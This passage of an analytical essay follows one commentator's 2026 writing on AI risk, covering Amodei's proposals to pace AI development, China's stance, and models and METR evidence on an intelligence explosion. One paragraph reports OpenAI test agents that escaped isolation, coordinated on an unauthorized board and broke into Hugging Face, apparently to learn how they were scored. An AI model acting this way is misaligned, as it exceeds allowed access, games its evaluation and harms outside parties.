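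Smith also used the word "superintelligence" more loosely than before. In December 2025 he had argued that an AI able to control the whole physical world would choose peace. The AI of July 2026 could not run a mine or a chip factory by itself, so an uneventful summer did not support that argument.

### Coxon's resignation

In *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, published on 14 September, Smith wrote that AI safety had just "hit the big time". On 9 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, had announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His announcement received 170 million views. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, agreed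 that AI could kill everyone and put the chance of this happening within ten years above 10 percent. He thought Anthropic was doing its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.

Smith wasn't sure why this resignation attracted so much more attention than earlier ones. Geoffrey Hinton had left Google over similar fears in 2023, and Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI in 2024. One possible reason was that OpenAI had published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem the day before, which its agents had found in 88 hours. The problem concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow and is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

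Another possible reason was the attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In July OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, and had supposedly isolated them from each other. METR's August investigation found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 had joined in breaking into Hugging Face. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how OpenAI was scoring the test. The attack did little damage, but it conflicts with how Smith had described AI to Shapira in March, as a dutiful slave that does only what its user asks.

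Politicians responded within days. Barack Obama urged Democrats to focus on AI risk, and Senator Bernie Sanders was drafting a ban on superintelligence with prison sentences of up to 20 years. Donald Trump resisted calls for a slowdown, though Smith mentioned rumors that Trump's advisers wanted him to act.

In March Smith had advised Shapira to frighten people about bioterrorism first. But Coxon's warning about superintelligence reached far more people than any warning about viruses, so Smith was probably wrong about which danger would get the public's attention. He had a better case for his other point, that people respond to small disasters, because the Hugging Face attack was a small disaster.

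### Amodei's proposal

In Smith's view, the most notable response was *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which Anthropic's chief executive argued that companies should increase AI's capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up (Amodei, 2026). One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The Hugging Face attack had also convinced him that a more capable group of agents with the same flaws could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might take over computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

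Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check whether it is keeping its safety promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Some of this could be illegal without government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, which would require some way to verify that everyone is complying.

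Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis quickly said they agreed with Amodei.

Amodei also explained why he had not supported slowing down in 2023. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers could have learned little from them about controlling dangerous AI. He compared such research to "trying to study the psychology of humans by performing experiments on bacteria". Current models can do these things, so he thinks even one or two extra years of research on them could greatly reduce the risk.

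In his subtitle, Smith wrote that skeptics and China still needed to become "properly scared". Anthropic can't complete Amodei's plan without them. The second step requires laws, and legislators will not pass laws against a danger that they and their voters consider imaginary. The third step requires China's cooperation. Even if Americans were frightened, their politicians would fear that a slowdown would give China the lead unless China was frightened too. And the US government would have no reason to offer a frightened China an agreement while American skeptics remained unconcerned.

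### Frightening the skeptics

Smith cited the survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues to show that the fear was not new. The researchers answered in late 2023, before capable agents existed, so the survey doesn't show what they thought in September 2026.

The survey is also weaker support for Smith's point than it seems. He used it to show that many researchers think AI could kill the human race, but the question covered "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Smith himself thinks AI is very unlikely to exterminate people but expects them to lose control of most decisions, so he could have answered with a high probability without believing that AI will kill anyone.

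Many skeptics also suspected that AI companies warned of extinction to make their products seem powerful enough to be worth buying, or to encourage strict rules that might keep out smaller competitors. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answers that the heads of AI companies were giving the same warnings before they had companies, and that experts with no ties to the industry are just as worried. He cites a newer survey, by Grace's group, of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics. Over half gave extinction or severe disempowerment at least a 10 percent chance, and 72 percent wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority.

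This is a good answer to the charge that the companies invented the danger, but it doesn't show that the researchers are right. Some skeptics have objections that have nothing to do with motives. Computer scientists' worries shouldn't change the mind of a biologist who thinks viruses can't be both very lethal and very contagious. Someone would have to show him where his biology is wrong.

### Frightening China

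Americans often treat China as the reason nothing can be done. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) says he often hears the argument that America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but it can't slow down unless China does, and China won't. In demanding that China be frightened, Smith attacks the last of these claims, and the argument fails if that claim is false.

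In September, China seemed not to share Silicon Valley's alarm about AI. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), a column by Catherine Thorbecke, reports that China dismissed the alarm as "fearmongering". According to Thorbecke, Beijing's more immediate worry was that people would use AI to tear society apart. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) reports that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI simply by shutting it down, blacking out the internet and arresting whoever was responsible.

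That confidence is reasonable for a system running in a Chinese data center, but much less so for one that has copied itself to computers abroad. Cutting the power also wouldn't stop a virus that is already spreading. Smith's main fear might therefore persuade Beijing more easily than Amodei's would. Chinese leaders already worry about people misusing AI, and they remember what Covid did to their country. Most of them can see the threat from a stranger with an obedient machine without accepting that a machine could have its own goals.

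Official language had changed somewhat by mid-November. *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, warned that in an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals that conflict with human expectations and might threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) quotes the analyst Matt Sheehan's judgment that no equally authoritative Chinese outlet had used stronger language about existential risk. But the article did not call for a slowdown, and it may not have represented government policy. A few days later Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen and said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. The short Chinese record of the meeting gives little more detail.

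Chinese companies were talking openly about recursive self-improvement. Zhipu wanted its next model to train itself completely, and Tencent's chief AI scientist called the general concept "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that these companies now believe in AGI but not in superintelligence.

Elementary game theory shows how fear of an AI race could make an agreement to slow down possible. Suppose, with invented scores, that the United States and China each get 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each government does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1. Now suppose both become convinced that an unrestrained race might destroy the winner too, so that racing alone is worth only 2. Each now prefers to slow down if the other does, because 3 is better than 2. But each would still race if it expected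 the other to, because 1 is better than 0, so both governments also need a way to check that the other is keeping the agreement.

Fear can also have the opposite effect. In 1939 Leo Szilard helped Albert Einstein write to President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb, and the letter helped start the American program to build one. A government that comes to believe in superintelligence might conclude that it must build it first. If the companies are as skeptical of superintelligence as jacquesthibs thinks, a campaign to change their minds could make them race harder. The campaign would have to convince Beijing that nobody, including whoever builds it first, can control such a system.

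### Naam, Garicano and Imas on diminishing returns

Two weeks after the September post, Smith's newsletter published a long essay by Ramez Naam. Smith had debated recursive self-improvement with Naam privately and persuaded him to write up his side. *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (Naam, 2026) argued that the danger was less urgent because an explosion was not imminent. Smith returned to the question on 20 November in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, which began by summarizing both sides.

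Smith attributes four arguments to Naam. OpenAI's own data show that AI automates only short pieces of the research process. Each improvement in AI should speed up research by less than the one before. Faster progress will require exponentially more money and computing power. In September, Naam saw no sign that progress was speeding up.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas disagree with that last claim but reach a similar conclusion. In Smith's summary, they find that AI progress has accelerated, but that each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last. They also estimate an economic model of recursive self-improvement and conclude that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely.

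A simplified version of such a model shows why. Suppose that each time AI becomes twice as capable, the next doubling requires *k* times as much research. Better AI also does more of the research, so suppose that each doubling multiplies the amount of research done per month by *m*. Then:

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × *k* / *m*

Say the first doubling takes 12 months and *m* is 2. If *k* is 3, the next doublings take 18 and 27 months, and progress slows even though AI is doing more of the work. If *k* is 1.5, they take 9 months, then less than 7, then about 5. The times shrink so quickly that any number of doublings would fit into four years. In reality, something such as chips or electricity would run out first, but AI might become vastly more capable before then.

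An explosion is therefore possible even if ideas get harder to find. Rising costs per unit of progress show that *k* is greater than 1, but *k* has to be greater than *m* to rule out an explosion. Naam's point about computing power is relevant to *m*, because if researchers need chips to test every idea, an AI that is twice as good at having ideas will do less than twice as much research.

### METR's findings at Anthropic

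The most important evidence on the other side came from METR, which investigated whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment from Anthropic but received free use of the company's models.

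METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. The answer depends considerably on how one does the calculation:

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
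|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |
| Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less specialized in doing well on tests than its competitors' models.

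METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it by October. If the company was progressing at twice its old speed, it would have progressed at about 1.2 times the old speed without AI. Ben Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

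Outsiders can't check much of this. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR's staff found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Smith complained that readers have to guess how much of the report to believe. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

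The findings are strong evidence against Naam's claim, made five weeks before METR published, that progress had not accelerated. They are much weaker evidence of an explosion. A single doubling of speed could be the start of one, or AI might have taken over the easiest parts of research and be unable to speed up the rest much. The test will be whether the speed doubles again, and whether the second doubling takes less time.

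### Is AI research like mathematics?

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, expects progress to become radically faster once AI is as good as the best human researchers, because it already works at about ten times human speed. In the passages Smith quotes, Patel argues that AI improves suddenly in any field where a computer can check its answers and it can practice thousands of times. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and three years later they solved a Millennium Prize problem. Patel thinks AI research also meets these two conditions. Much of that research involves trying a huge number of modest ideas and borrowing methods from neighboring fields, which suits AI because it is extremely persistent and knows every field.

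AI research is partly like this. A researcher can run a new training method and see whether the model scores higher. But while a computer can check a proof without training anything, the only sure way to find out whether a method works on a very large model is to train one, which can take months and occupy a whole data center. An AI that thinks ten times as fast still has to wait for the result. It could save time by testing ideas on small models and choosing more carefully which to try on large ones, but methods that work on a small scale sometimes fail on a large one.

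Patel's argument is weakest where research depends on judgment, since models did much worse on the METR tasks that required it. He is probably right about the parts of AI research that involve improving a measurable result, such as the cost of training. He and Naam disagree about how much of AI research those parts make up.

### Would slowing down help?

Smith wrote that almost every discussion of AI safety he heard in San Francisco was about whether an intelligence explosion was near and whether to slow AI development to prevent it. He increasingly doubted that this was the right discussion. He thought slowing down would help if AI progressed steadily, but that a sudden explosion would outpace alignment research.

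Researchers learn to control AI mainly by studying the models they have. If each generation is somewhat more capable than the last, the lessons from one will mostly apply to the next, and a slower pace gives researchers longer to learn them. If AI becomes godlike within weeks, everything they know will come from systems far weaker than the one they have to control. Amodei made the same point about 2023 with his comparison to bacteria. A pause followed by an explosion might give researchers two more years with the models of 2026, then leave them facing a system those models had not prepared them for.

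The argument is sound if the explosion will be equally sudden whenever it comes, but how sudden it is depends partly on what companies decide. AI can accelerate its own development only if companies give it chips, let it run experiments and train new models on what it finds. In the model above, *k* depends mostly on how hard the research is, but companies can control *m*. In the explosive case, *k* is 1.5. If a rule stopped companies from using better AI to do more research, *m* would be 1 instead of 2, and the second and third doublings would take 18 and 27 months instead of 9 and 7. Progress would then be gradual even though the technology was the same, and Smith accepts that pacing helps when progress is gradual.

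Ten days after Smith's post, though not in reply to it, Amodei (2026) proposed a limit of this sort. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined legislation that would include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". Amodei still rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because it might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

Smith's objection therefore works against a pause that simply ends, but it is much weaker against a lasting limit on using AI to speed up AI research. Such a limit would have to cover every company that could start an intelligence explosion, and a company would gain more by secretly breaking it than by breaking an ordinary safety rule. Chips would also keep getting better and more plentiful while the limit was in force, so an explosion that began after it failed might be faster than one that began today. Outside evaluators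 could catch some violations in the United States, but they couldn't detect any in Chinese laboratories unless China let them in.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks Amodei's plan doesn't go far enough. He believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so it can't do this alone. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China proved determined to race, America would resume as slowly as it could without losing. This reverses the reasoning Thompson often hears, because America would slow down first to find out whether China would follow. Lifland's plan depends on Smith's missing piece, since a pause would signal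 seriousness only to a government that believes the risk is real.

In March, Smith did not know whether drastic action should include a pause. By late November, he argued against relying on a pause to survive an intelligence explosion, but he had a reason to favor a slower pace if there was no explosion. This does not go as far as Lifland's position and is closer to Amodei's.

Smith's fear of engineered pandemics gives him another reason to want a slower pace, one that doesn't depend on alignment research. An AI could help an attacker without being anywhere near godlike, so the danger might arrive during steady progress. A slower pace would give governments more time to clean indoor air and set up early-warning systems. But the teenager in his August scenario doesn't have the world's best model, so a slowdown would help against him only if it also delayed the cheaper models that follow the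 leaders, including those that Chinese companies release for anyone to download.
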